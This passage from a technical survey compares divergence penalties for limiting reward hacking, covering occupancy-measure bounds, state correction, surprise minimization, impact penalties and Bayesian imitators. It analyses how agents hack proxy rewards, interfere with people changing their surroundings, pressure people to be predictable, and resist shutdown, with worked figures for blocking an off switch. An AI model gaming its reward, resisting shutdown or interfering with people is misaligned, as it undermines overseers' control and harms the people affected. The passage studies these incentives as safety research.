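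A small total divergence over actions guarantees a small divergence over states, but a large one need not change the states much. If the reference policy never delays an insulin dose by three minutes, a controller that does so has an infinite action divergence, even though the patient's glucose hardly changes. Long tasks make this problem worse because the total grows with every departure from the reference, including harmless ones. To do anything useful over thousands of steps, an agent must be allowed a large total divergence, and a limit that loose gives little protection.

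### A guarantee for correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues penalize divergence between occupancy measures directly. A policy's discounted reward is the average reward under its occupancy measure, so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same amount under any reward function of states and actions. Occupancy measures are therefore natural to compare when the true reward is unknown.

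The guarantee assumes that the proxy works well for ordinary behaviour, meaning that it correlates positively with the true reward under the reference policy. The correlation r is the average product of the two rewards under that policy, after each is shifted to have mean zero and scaled to have standard deviation one. A proxy with positive r is called *r-correlated*. A learned reward model usually meets this condition. If its mean squared error on the reference policy's behaviour is at most 10% of the variance of the true reward, r is at least 0.9. Under this definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for an r-correlated proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy, because the designers might then have been better off using the reference policy itself.

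The guarantee uses chi-squared divergence, which for distributions P and Q is

$$\chi^2(P\|Q)=\sum_x \frac{P(x)^2}{Q(x)}-1$$

Let Δ_true and Δ_proxy be the agent's improvements over the reference in the two rewards, each in units of that reward's standard deviation under the reference. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{true}}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\pi_0})}\right)$$

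The proof uses the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain, which is the standardized proxy minus r times the standardized true reward. Under the reference policy, this unexplained part has an average of zero and a variance of 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation under the reference policy times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. If the average of the standardized proxy rises by more than this limit for the unexplained part, the average true reward must have risen too.

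An agent can therefore be sure of an improvement only if it gains enough proxy reward for its divergence. The agent's proxy gain can't exceed √χ², which also limits how large an improvement the theorem can ever promise:

| Correlation r | Proxy gain needed, as a multiple of √χ² | Largest true gain the theorem can promise, as a multiple of √χ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.27 |
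| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.05 |

With a weakly correlated proxy, almost no policy will pass the test. For every r, Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which some policy is better than the reference on both rewards but the right-hand side is never positive. An agent that maximizes the right-hand side there either keeps the reference policy or chooses another that is guaranteed to be no worse. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases, for every r, in which maximizing the right-hand side produces the best possible policy.

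*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) derives a tighter bound by working out the worst true reward that has the given correlation with the proxy. For r = 0.9, a chi-squared divergence of 1 and a proxy gain of 0.6 standard deviations, the original theorem guarantees a true gain of 0.18 and the tighter bound guarantees 0.19. The difference is larger when the agent does badly, but the two bounds guarantee an improvement in exactly the same cases.

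The weak point is that designers can't calculate r, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, without knowing the true reward, and estimating it from people's ratings of a sample can miss rare disasters. Suppose the proxy matches the true reward perfectly except for an event that the reference causes once in a million steps, which lowers the true reward by 1,000 times its usual standard deviation. That event contributes as much variance as everything else combined, so the correlation is about 0.71. A sample of 10,000 steps would have a 1% chance of including the event, and without it the estimated correlation would be 1.

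### Why action penalties have no such guarantee

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that no averaged penalty on actions can give a similar guarantee. The result covers all f-divergences, which average a convex function of the probability ratio and include KL and chi-squared divergence. It holds even if the average is rescaled with any increasing function. For each such penalty and each r below 1, there is an environment with an r-correlated proxy in which some policy improves the penalized objective while lowering the true reward.

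The environment has only four states. In two of them, the proxy and the true reward agree, and the agent can do nothing to leave. In the third, the true reward is 1 and the proxy is −1. In the fourth, the true reward is −1 and the proxy is 1. The agent can move from the third state to the fourth but cannot return. At each step in the third state, the reference policy makes this move with probability 1 − γ, and the bad policy makes it with twice that probability.

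With r = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the bad policy leaves with probability 0.02 instead of 0.01. The proxy reward rises by 0.083 and the true reward falls by the same amount, but the averaged KL penalty is only 0.00033 nats. The penalty coefficient would have to be above 254 to make the bad policy look worse than the reference. With γ = 0.999 it would have to be above about 2,600, and it keeps growing as γ approaches one. (These figures are direct calculations from the paper's construction.)

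The theorem lets the environment depend on the penalty the designers chose. In any one environment, a high enough coefficient still keeps the agent at the reference. The construction also depends on averaging the divergence. The bad policy's total discounted divergence is about 0.03 nats at both values of γ, so a penalty on the total would need a coefficient of only about 2.6. A cap on the total divergence doesn't guarantee an improvement, but it limits the damage. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that a total of C nats can lower the average true reward by at most √(2C).

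### Chi-squared divergence and KL divergence

Chi-squared divergence penalizes an agent much more heavily than KL does for doing what the reference policy rarely does, because it averages the ratios of the agent's probabilities to the reference's rather than the logarithms of those ratios. If the agent reaches a state 1,000 times as often as the reference does, each visit counts as 999 (the ratio minus 1) in the chi-squared average but only 6.9 (the ratio's natural logarithm) in the KL average.

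A 10% quantilizer has a KL divergence of at most 2.3 nats and a chi-squared divergence of at most 9 from the reference policy. It can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to at most 0.001%. A general policy with the same limit on chi-squared divergence can raise it to 0.3%, and one with the same limit on KL divergence can raise it to about 20%.

Chi-squared divergence also suits the proof better, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality converts it directly into a bound on how far an average can move. The bound requires finite variance under the reference policy, so it doesn't apply to some heavy-tailed rewards, including the earlier example that exceeds x with probability 1/x². When the variance is finite, an agent can't gain much proxy reward while keeping chi-squared divergence near zero, though it can while keeping KL divergence near zero.

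### Training with an occupancy penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues train the additional network as a *discriminator*, which learns to distinguish the states and actions the agent visits from those the reference policy visits. If a state-action pair makes up 2% of the agent's data and 1% of the reference's, a well-trained discriminator gives odds of two to one that the agent produced it. The discriminator's output d is the logarithm of these odds, which is the log-ratio of the two occupancy measures.

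Each round of training then has four steps:

1. Run both the agent and the reference, and record the states and actions.
2. Update the discriminator on the two sets of recordings.
3. Subtract a penalty from the proxy reward at every recorded step. With λ as the penalty coefficient, this is λd for KL divergence and λe^d/√χ² for the square root of chi-squared divergence, apart from a constant.
4. Update the agent with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on the adjusted rewards.

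An agent that looks ahead learns to avoid choices that lead to unfamiliar states, because the penalty applies while it is in them. In the two-room example, it would receive the penalty at every step in the second room.

Laidlaw and colleagues limited how much the discriminator could change any single reward, because training otherwise failed with numerical errors. The results changed little when they made the limit ten times larger or smaller. However, the limit also caps the penalty for visiting a state the reference policy never reaches, so the trained agents faced a weaker penalty than the one in the theorem.

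A poorly trained discriminator weakens the penalty further. Liu and colleagues found that agents trained this way still visited some states and actions that the reference rarely or never reaches, which they attributed to updating the discriminator too few times in each round. Training it more thoroughly greatly reduced these visits.

### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in the traffic and insulin simulations described earlier and in three other environments. In the pandemic simulation, the agent sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy omits the political damage from some decisions. The reference policy imitates a mixture of designed strategies and strategies that governments used. In a small gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes but can also stand in a sprinkler, which makes every tomato appear watered. Its reference policy was trained on the true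 reward but acts at random 10% of the time. The last environment fine-tunes a chatbot by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with a small reward model as the proxy and a much larger one as the true reward.

In all five environments, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference, and the correlation broke down when an agent optimized the proxy without a penalty. The researchers then trained agents with each type of penalty at a range of coefficients, using five random seeds for each. The table gives the median true reward at the coefficient reported for each method, and higher is better:

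| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Gridworld | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Action chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| State KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | 7.07 | – |
| State chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 | – |
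| State-action KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | – |
| State-action chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | – |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | – |

The insulin task gives the clearest evidence against action penalties. The KL penalty on actions did no better than the reference at any of the 14 coefficients tested, while the chi-squared penalty on states and actions achieved about 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. We would expect this from the drift calculation, because small changes in dose accumulate in the patient's body.

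In the traffic task, an action penalty worked nearly as well as the best occupancy penalty, and the chi-squared penalty on states alone barely improved on the reference policy. In the pandemic task, penalties on states alone did best, but they achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement. Whether it is better to penalize states alone or states with actions therefore depends on the task. The theorem covers penalties on states alone only when the rewards don't depend on the action.

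For the gridworld, the paper's full results include higher scores for the KL penalties than its main table does, at 7.62 for states and 7.32 for states with actions. Both are still well below the chi-squared scores. The best chi-squared agents also scored higher than the agent trained on the true reward, so that agent's score isn't an upper limit on performance.

A more serious objection is that the researchers chose coefficients by looking at the true reward, which designers of a real system couldn't do, as Liu and colleagues point out. The full results partly answer this objection. In all four simulations, the chi-squared occupancy penalty worked best with a coefficient of 0.2 times the proxy's standard deviation under the reference, and designers can measure that standard deviation. With this coefficient, the penalty on states and actions beat the reference clearly in three tasks and by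 a negligible amount in the pandemic task. The theorem gives this coefficient for a correlation of about 0.98. But nobody knew in advance that 0.2 would work, and four tasks are too few to establish a general rule.

A badly chosen coefficient can lead to very poor results. In traffic, halving the best coefficient caused some runs to hack the reward, and halving it again gave a median of −54,350. In the insulin task, a coefficient five times the best one gave −113,300, far worse than the reference the agent started from. In theory, a stronger penalty should bring the agent back towards the reference, so training probably failed. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports that in some other gridworlds, no coefficient makes the penalized objective favour the good policy.

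### Chatbots and agents that use tools

The table has no separate results for occupancy penalties on the chatbot because they are the same as action penalties there. If a whole reply counts as a single action, the state is just the user's prompt, and prompts come from the same dataset whichever policy answers them. The probability of the prompt therefore cancels from every ratio, and any f-divergence between occupancy measures equals the average, over prompts, of the divergence between the policies' distributions of replies.

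Treating each token as a separate action gives the same result for KL divergence, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each text, so any difference in the texts that two policies reach already appears in their token choices. The equality holds only if the action penalty is a discounted total rather than an average.

The choice between KL and chi-squared divergence still matters. The chatbot beat the reference at five chi-squared coefficients spanning a factor of 100, but at only two neighbouring KL coefficients. When another language model compared the replies with the reference's, the five chi-squared runs had win rates between 52% and 54%. Four of the KL runs did at best about as well, but one had hacked the reward and won only 12% of the time.

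Laidlaw and colleagues give two reasons why the penalties differ in most other environments: the environment can respond unpredictably, and different actions can lead to the same state. Both apply to agents with tools, but the second seems more important. If the state is the complete transcript, including every tool's output, each state still has only one history. The tools' randomness is the same under both policies, so it cancels from the ratio of their transcript probabilities, and the total KL divergence over actions still equals the divergence over transcripts.

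People usually care more about the files, accounts or machines an agent works on than about the transcript of its actions. Many different sequences of commands can leave a database empty, and many more can leave it intact. The KL divergence summed over actions is therefore only an upper limit on the divergence between the resulting states. It can be large even when the agent uses unusual commands to reach an ordinary result, which a penalty on the state of the database would allow.

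Averaging the divergence over tokens or tool calls can hide a large change in one of them. If the first of 100 tool calls deletes the database with probability 0.5 instead of 0.01 and the rest follow the reference, the average divergence is only 0.016 nats per call. The same average also allows a larger total divergence on longer tasks. At 0.001 nats per token, a 200-token reply accumulates 0.2 nats, which limits an outcome with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference to a probability of about 2%. A 20,000-token task accumulates 20 nats, which is enough for the agent to guarantee an outcome that the reference would produce once in 485 million tasks.

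## Penalties on unfamiliar states and the incentives they create

Occupancy divergence is one of several measures of how familiar an agent's surroundings are. A penalty based on any of them allows unusual actions as long as the surroundings stay familiar. The measures differ in what counts as familiar, which affects how the agent responds when other people change its surroundings.

### Four measures of familiarity

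Occupancy divergence compares how often the agent and the reference policy visit each state, whereas a *density* penalty uses only the recordings. Designers fit a probability model to the recorded states and penalize the agent for entering states that are unlikely under the model. *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this approach to steer an agent from low-density to high-density regions (OOD means out of distribution, or unlike the data). In *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2022) subtract the bonus that researchers often add to encourage exploration, so that the agent avoids actions whose results can't be predicted from the data.

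*State correction* trains the agent to return to recorded states after something pushes it away from them. *Surprise minimization* rewards the agent for reaching states similar to those it has already seen in the current run, so it needs no recordings.

Density and occupancy divergence penalties can create opposite incentives. Suppose a robot restocks a hospital storeroom. Under the reference policy, the room has its usual layout 90% of the time, and nurses have rearranged it the other 10%. The robot could prevent the rearranging by blocking the shelves. A density penalty, the negative logarithm of a state's probability in the recordings, averages 0.325 nats if the robot leaves the nurses alone and 0.105 nats if it blocks them, so it favours blocking. The occupancy divergence penalty is zero if the robot leaves them alone, because it then sees each layout as often as the reference policy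 does, and 0.105 nats if it blocks them.

This advantage of occupancy divergence depends on comparing the two policies in the same world. If the nurses rearrange the room in a new way after the recordings end, both measures penalize the robot for being there.

Impact penalties look similar to penalties on unfamiliar states, but they measure change instead of familiarity. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes them as subtracting from the reward a multiple of the distance between the current state and a chosen baseline state. If the baseline is what would have happened without the agent, the agent isn't penalized for a new state that would have come about anyway, but it can be penalized for causing a familiar one. For example, a robot can be penalized for breaking a vial on a ward where vials often break.

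### Training an agent to return to recorded states

State correction comes from offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from recordings that rarely cover every situation it will meet. *State Deviation Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Its starting position is 17 numbers, each drawn at random from a small range. A standard dataset has up to a million samples but only about 1,000 starting positions, so a new run will almost certainly start somewhere slightly different. Errors can then accumulate as each unfamiliar state leads to another.

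Their method, State Deviation Correction (SDC), first trains two models on the recordings. A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and action. A transition model predicts it from the current state alone, and so describes where the recorded behaviour usually leads. The policy then learns as follows:

1. Take a recorded state and add a small random disturbance.
2. Let the policy choose an action in the disturbed state.
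3. Use the dynamics model to predict where that action leads.
4. Use the transition model to predict where the recorded behaviour would have led from the original state.
5. Adjust the policy to bring the two predictions closer together while also increasing its estimated reward.

For the insulin controller, this might mean changing a recorded glucose reading from 7 to 8 and training the controller to choose a dose that brings glucose to the level it would have reached from 7. The method predicts only one step ahead because the dynamics model is more accurate over short distances. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the number of expert recordings, SDC did much better than methods that constrain only actions. However, it needs a separate penalty that lowers the estimated value of unrecorded actions. It also trains the policy only on small disturbances, which may not prepare it for large changes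 in its environment.

Recordings often include bad states, and returning to one of those is not much of an improvement. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, propose a method called SCAS that aims for recorded states with high estimated value. If N(s′|s) is the probability that recorded behaviour leads from state s to state s′, and V(s′) is the value of s′, the target distribution is

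$$N^*(s'|s)=\frac{N(s'|s)\,e^{\alpha V(s')}}{Z(s)}$$

This is the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with next states in place of actions and α in place of 1/β. Mao and colleagues prove that in a deterministic world, the policy that best fits this target at recorded states has the same exponential form, with the recorded behaviour as its reference. In a recorded state, it therefore only takes actions that were recorded there, even though its training target concerns only states.

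The benchmarks were 12 datasets of simulated robots moving and six of a four-legged robot navigating mazes. The table compares SCAS with SDC and with implicit Q-learning (IQL), which has no state correction. Scores are totals over the datasets, and an expert gets about 100 on each dataset.

| Method | Locomotion total | Maze total | Training time, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDC | 714.6 | 289.2 | 420 |
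| IQL | 718.8 | 392.4 | 100 |
| SCAS | 810.1 | 410.8 | 140 |

SCAS used the same settings for every dataset, whereas SDC was tuned for each one. But the locomotion total makes the improvement look more general than it was. SCAS had the best score on only five of the 12 datasets. About 83 points of its 95-point lead over SDC came from the four datasets with the one-legged Hopper robot.

Mao and colleagues also tested the trained policies while adding random noise to their actions for varying numbers of steps. SCAS scored higher than SDC and two action-focused methods at the different noise levels, and its performance fell less. This is good evidence that state correction helps an agent recover from accidental disturbances, but it doesn't show what the agent would do if people had deliberately changed its surroundings.

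SCAS performed much better when the value term had a fairly large weight α than at α = 0, where it returns the agent to recorded states without preferring better ones. But the values come from the reward, so if the reward is a flawed proxy, SCAS will steer towards recorded states that the proxy overrates. The benchmarks did not test this because their reward was also the measure of success.

Jiang, Yao and Tan (2023), in *Contextual Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that returning to the data may not be the best response to a disturbance. Their method balances returning to the data against the immediate reward available in the disturbed state. It scored 101.2 against SDC's 48.2 on one set of Hopper recordings, though SDC was slightly better on two HalfCheetah sets.

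### Minimizing surprise

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, train agents with no recordings and no task reward. During each run, the program fits a probability model to the states the agent has seen so far. The agent's reward for reaching a new state is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it just beforehand:

$$r_t=\log p_{t-1}(s_t)$$

The method suits environments that become disorderly unless the agent acts. In Tetris, blocks pile up in changing patterns, so the agent minimizes surprise by clearing them. After 3,000 rounds of training, it played without losing and did about as well as an agent trained with a penalty for losing. Simulated robots learned to keep their balance for a similar reason. In an environment where little happens by itself, the agent may be able to avoid surprise by doing nothing.

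Surprise minimization does not always make an agent timid. Berseth and colleagues give the example of a robot that builds a shelter because the weather outside keeps changing. If eight kinds of weather are equally common, each observation outdoors carries log 8, or about 2.1 nats, of surprise. Suppose building the shelter causes 50 nats of extra surprise and the view inside never changes. After about 24 observations indoors, the robot has avoided as much surprise as the building work caused. A penalty on actions would penalize any unusual steps in building the shelter, but surprise minimization counts only the unfamiliar states along the way.

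In one simulation, enemies chase the agent through a building where the doors to a safe room move between runs. The trained agent searches for the doors, accepting more surprise early on in return for much less later. It needed an exploration bonus to discover this strategy. An agent that values predictability may therefore undertake a large and unfamiliar project to make its future more predictable.

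Designers can also start the probability model with states they want, which makes the method resemble a density penalty. Berseth and colleagues used chosen Tetris boards to make the agent imitate patterns, and eight recorded walks to help a robot learn to walk with fewer falls. They suggest that surprise minimization might also discourage unusual behaviour caused by a badly specified reward, but leave this for future work. The result would depend heavily on what the state includes, since a change that the agent's sensors don't record can't count as surprising.

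### Quantilizing over states

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) apply quantilization to states instead of actions. Their agent wanders at random until it has visited every state. It then picks a state uniformly at random from those whose observed reward is at least a threshold δ, goes to it and stays there.

Unlike Taylor's quantilizer, this agent has no reference policy based on human behaviour. It is equally likely to choose any state above the threshold, including ones no person would bring about. The method protects against a false reward by spreading the choice over many states, and it works only if most high-scoring states are good.

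Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and at most m of the n states have a false observed reward. With δ = 1 − √(m/n), Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent's long-run average true reward falls short of the best possible by at most

$$1-\left(1-\sqrt{m/n}\right)^2$$

If 0.1% of states have false rewards, the shortfall is at most about 0.06. The proof assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, that it can stay in any state, and that many states have high rewards. In many real tasks, trying every state would be dangerous because the agent could cause lasting damage during its initial exploration.

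The method was tested in a gridworld of 25 squares. One square appeared to give a reward of 1 but gave 0, and one, two or four good squares gave 0.9. Empty squares gave 0.1. The table shows average true reward for ordinary Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and for quantilizers with three thresholds. The last column shows the expected result, calculated directly from the definition.

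| Good squares | Q-learning | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 | Exact definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 | 0.72 |

The exact value is the same for all three thresholds, because each excludes the empty squares and keeps the good ones and the false one. With two or four good squares, the results are close to this value. With one good square, two of the three results are far below it, so the tested agents probably did not follow the definition exactly. Quantilizing still beat Q-learning in every case, but by much less when there were few good squares.

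### What an agent gains from familiar surroundings

An agent can keep its surroundings familiar by stopping people from changing them. The closest experimental evidence comes from impact penalties that use the starting state as a baseline. Krakovna and colleagues point out that some safe exploration methods share this baseline, because they train a policy to return to states that are likely at the start of a run.

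The test is a small simulated sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent's goal is elsewhere, and it can get there just as quickly whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. The agent leaves the dish alone when there is no penalty, but removes it under the starting-state baseline, because nobody can restore the starting state once the person has eaten the sushi.

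Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted removes this incentive but creates another. In a second test, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts it back and lets it break, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action, and by predicting that action's later effects. This works in their gridworlds, though they don't claim to have solved the general problem.

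A density penalty could make an agent interfere in the same way that the starting-state baseline does. If the storeroom robot has only seen the old layout, it avoids further penalties by putting the shelves back. It might also block a repair that isn't in its recordings, even if the repair would correct a fault in the robot. These predictions are inferred from how the penalty works. The sushi experiment supports them only by analogy, because it tested an impact penalty.

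People can also be a source of surprise. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) considers an agent that runs a car factory and receives a penalty when it expects output to vary too much. The penalty discourages reckless investments and encourages the agent to gather information, but it also gives the agent a reason to pressure people to behave more predictably, possibly to a degree incompatible with their freedom or dignity. Although this penalty is on uncertainty, the argument should also apply to surprise minimization, which directly rewards predictable surroundings.

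A penalty on unfamiliar states can also keep an agent from reaching better ones. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes an agent that keeps replanning within the area it knows and never enters the unknown area where its goal lies. This happens when the penalty on uncertainty is too high or the agent plans too few steps ahead. The hesitation is sensible if the unknown area may be dangerous, but a penalty based only on familiarity discourages useful novelty as much as dangerous novelty.

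A pessimistic agent instead considers several plausible models of the world and judges each plan by the worst result any of them predicts. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) proves that, with high probability, causing an event that has never happened before won't help such an agent earn reward. The theorem doesn't cover whether the agent would interfere when somebody else is about to cause such an event.

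### KL penalties also make some states more valuable

A KL penalty on actions does not mention states, so it may seem free of these incentives. But an agent that plans ahead takes future penalties into account, and they are larger in some states than in others. With Q(s, a) for the long-run value of action a in state s, later penalties included, the earlier formula for the best policy's score, β log Z, gives the value of being in the state:

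$$V(s)=\beta\log\sum_a \pi_0(a|s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$$

This value is never below the average that the reference policy would get from Q and never above the best Q available. Where it lies between them depends on how likely the reference is to take the better actions. The following examples use β = 1 and assume that every action other than the one described is worth zero:

| What the reference does in the state | Reference's average | Value to the agent |
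|---|---|---|
| Always takes an action worth 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Takes an action worth 10 half the time | 5 | 9.31 |
| Takes an action worth 10 once in 1,000 times | 0.01 | 3.14 |
| Never takes an action worth 10 | 0 | 0 |

The agent prefers the second state to the first, although the reference does equally well in both, because in the second the agent can take the better action every time with a penalty of only 0.69 nats. The action worth 10 adds nothing in the last state because taking it would incur an infinite penalty. An agent with a KL penalty therefore favours states where the reference already earns plenty of proxy reward, or where the reference takes a high-reward action often enough to keep the penalty for departing from it small. The penalty for departing is also small wherever a learned imitator is uncertain about what the person would do.

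This gives the storeroom robot another possible reason to restore the old layout. If the reference gets more proxy reward there than among the rearranged shelves, the old layout has a higher value. But the robot is also penalized for actions the reference would be unlikely to take, including moving the shelves back. The incentive is weaker when training adjusts each step's divergence separately and ignores the step's effect on later penalties.

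### Four cases

For the storeroom robot, the state penalty depends on how densely past recordings cover the robot's current state, while the KL penalty applies to its actions.

| Case | KL penalty on actions | Penalty on unfamiliar states |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses rearrange the shelves | Nothing for the new layout itself | A penalty at every step until the old layout returns |
| The robot discards the last box of a scarce drug, much as it discards expired boxes | A small penalty, once | A penalty for as long as the shelf is empty, if that is rare in the recordings |
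| The robot carries a box by a strange but safe route | A large penalty, possibly infinite | Little or none once the box arrives |
| Staff try to switch the robot off | A penalty if resisting is unusual for the reference | Depends on how designers treat the switched-off state |

One advantage of the KL penalty is that it doesn't directly reward a robot for putting shelves back after nurses rearrange them. But it still compares the robot's actions with what the reference policy would do in the new layout, and a reference model trained only on the old layout may predict those actions poorly.

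If the reference policy discards the last box of the scarce drug with probability 0.2, an agent that always discards it incurs a KL penalty of only 1.6 nats. A state penalty is better at discouraging an empty shelf, but it does not measure whether the loss is permanent. If the shelf was often empty in the recordings because deliveries came every morning, an empty shelf still counts as familiar after deliveries have stopped. An impact penalty based on which states remain reachable would be higher when the shelf can no longer be restocked.

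The state penalty is clearly better for the strange route, because the robot can deliver the box in a new way without changing anything people care about. This advantage disappears if the state includes the robot's exact position and the penalty weights an unusual position as heavily as a missing drug.

Shutdown is more complicated because an ordinary reward already gives an agent a reason to avoid it. As *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) notes, an agent can't earn reward while it is off. A KL penalty discourages resistance only to the extent that the reference policy avoids it. Suppose the reference would block the off switch once in a million times, and β is the weight on the penalty. If staying on is worth 10β more to the agent than being off, the best policy blocks the switch about 2% of the time, and if it is worth 20β more, 99.8% of the time. A reference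 that never blocks the switch would rule this out.

With a state penalty, the robot's incentive to accept or resist shutdown depends on whether penalties continue after it is switched off. If they stop, the robot can escape the penalty for unfamiliar surroundings by being shut down. If "off" is a lasting state that the recordings never contain, the penalty continues, and the robot has an additional reason to resist. Including shutdowns in the recordings reduces this penalty, but a density measure still penalises being off more than being on if being on is more common. Occupancy divergence avoids the problem if people try to switch off the robot and the reference equally often, because accepting shutdown then matches the reference.

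These conclusions about shutdown follow from the definitions, not from experiments with real or simulated off switches. They also depend on the sign of the reward. The insulin controller's reward is usually negative, so under either kind of penalty, an agent like it might gain from being switched off.

### When no penalty weight works

Even if a penalty's side incentives are harmless, it must be strong enough to prevent reward hacking and weak enough to allow improvement. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (June 2026) tested whether any weight on an occupancy penalty could do both.

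The test compared three policies in each of four gridworlds. The *frozen* policy was the reference, trained in a version where hacking was impossible. The *hacking* policy maximized the observed reward, and the *oracle* policy maximized the true one. Let J be a policy's observed reward and D its divergence from the reference, with subscripts F, H and O for the three policies. A penalty with weight λ ranks the oracle above the frozen policy only if

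$$\lambda<\frac{J_O-J_F}{D_O}$$

If the hacking policy is further from the reference than the oracle is, the penalty ranks the oracle above it only if

$$\lambda>\frac{J_H-J_O}{D_H-D_O}$$

Suppose the oracle gains 4 units of observed reward over the reference at a divergence of 2. It then scores higher than the reference only if λ is below 2. If hacking earns 16 units more than the oracle at a divergence of 12, the oracle scores higher than the hack only if λ is above 1.6, so a value such as 1.8 works. If the hack's divergence is only 3, λ would have to be above 16, so no weight works. When the hack is closer to the reference than the oracle and also earns more observed reward, it scores higher than the oracle at any penalty weight.

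The researchers made each trained policy slightly random in two ways. One, called soft-Q, favours actions with higher estimated value, and the other takes a random action 5% of the time. They then estimated rewards and divergences from 1,000 runs of each policy. The table gives the share of ten training seeds for which some weight ranked the oracle above both other policies:

| Gridworld | Soft-Q, √χ² | Soft-Q, KL | 5% random, √χ² | 5% random, KL |
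|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | 0% | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Absent Supervisor | 100% | 100% | 40% | 50% |
| Tomato Watering | 0% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Rocks and Diamonds | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

No seed had a suitable weight in nine of the 16 combinations. In the other seven, some seeds did, but the suitable values might differ between seeds, so designers couldn't necessarily choose one in advance. In Rocks and Diamonds, a switch raises the observed reward for rocks to ten times the reward for diamonds, and no weight ever favoured the oracle.

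The second inequality is reversed in the paper's list of separate cases, although the general formula above it is correct. This is probably a misprint, but the percentages would be unreliable if the calculation had used the reversed inequality. The test also ranked finished policies without training any agent under the penalty. Such an agent might have found another policy that improved on the reference without hacking.

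The results also depend on the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues found a penalty weight that worked in their tomato-watering gridworld, where the reference needed only a small improvement. Even a strong penalty can allow a change that small. The frozen reference policies in the 2026 test had never trained in the full environments, and the oracle sometimes had to depart much further from them.

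## When the reference is a Bayesian model of a trusted person

Designers who want an agent to act like a trusted person usually have to keep it close to a model of that person instead. In the earlier example of the nurse, an agent that matched the model exactly was still infinitely far from her in KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues prove that this can happen however good the model is. For any small ε, the agent and the trusted policy can both be within ε nats of the reference policy while the agent's divergence from the trusted policy is infinite. This happens, for example, when the agent and the reference policy both assign probability ε/2 to an action that the trusted policy never takes.

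KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule that two towns each within 10 km of a third can't be more than 20 km apart. An agent can therefore stay close to an imitator that is close to the person, yet end up far from the person. Training the imitator minimizes KL(person ‖ imitator), which hardly penalizes it for giving some probability to actions the person wouldn't take. The agent can then take those actions and incur only a small KL penalty.

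More records of the nurse would shrink the problem in her case. A simple estimate of the probability that she withholds a dose is the number of withheld doses plus one, divided by the total number of doses plus two. After 10,000 doses with none withheld, the estimate is about one in 10,000, and an agent needs 9.2 nats of KL divergence to withhold a dose for certain, up from 5.3 nats when the probability is 0.5%. But the records cover only situations that have already arisen, and the paper's main theorem is about what an agent can do once something new has happened.

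### How a Bayesian imitator predicts

A Bayesian imitator starts with many hypotheses about how the person behaves. Each hypothesis gives a probability for every action in every situation, and each has a weight that expresses how plausible it was at the start. After every action, the imitator multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that action, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. Its prediction is the weighted average. With h for the history so far and w(ν|h) for the current weight of hypothesis ν, the imitator ξ gives action a the probability

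$$\xi(a|h)=\sum_{\nu}w(\nu|h)\,\nu(a|h)$$

Over a whole sequence of actions, this average is at least w(ν) times the probability that ν gives to the sequence, because the other terms can't be negative. It follows that

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\nu\|\xi)\;\le\;\log\frac{1}{w(\nu)}$$

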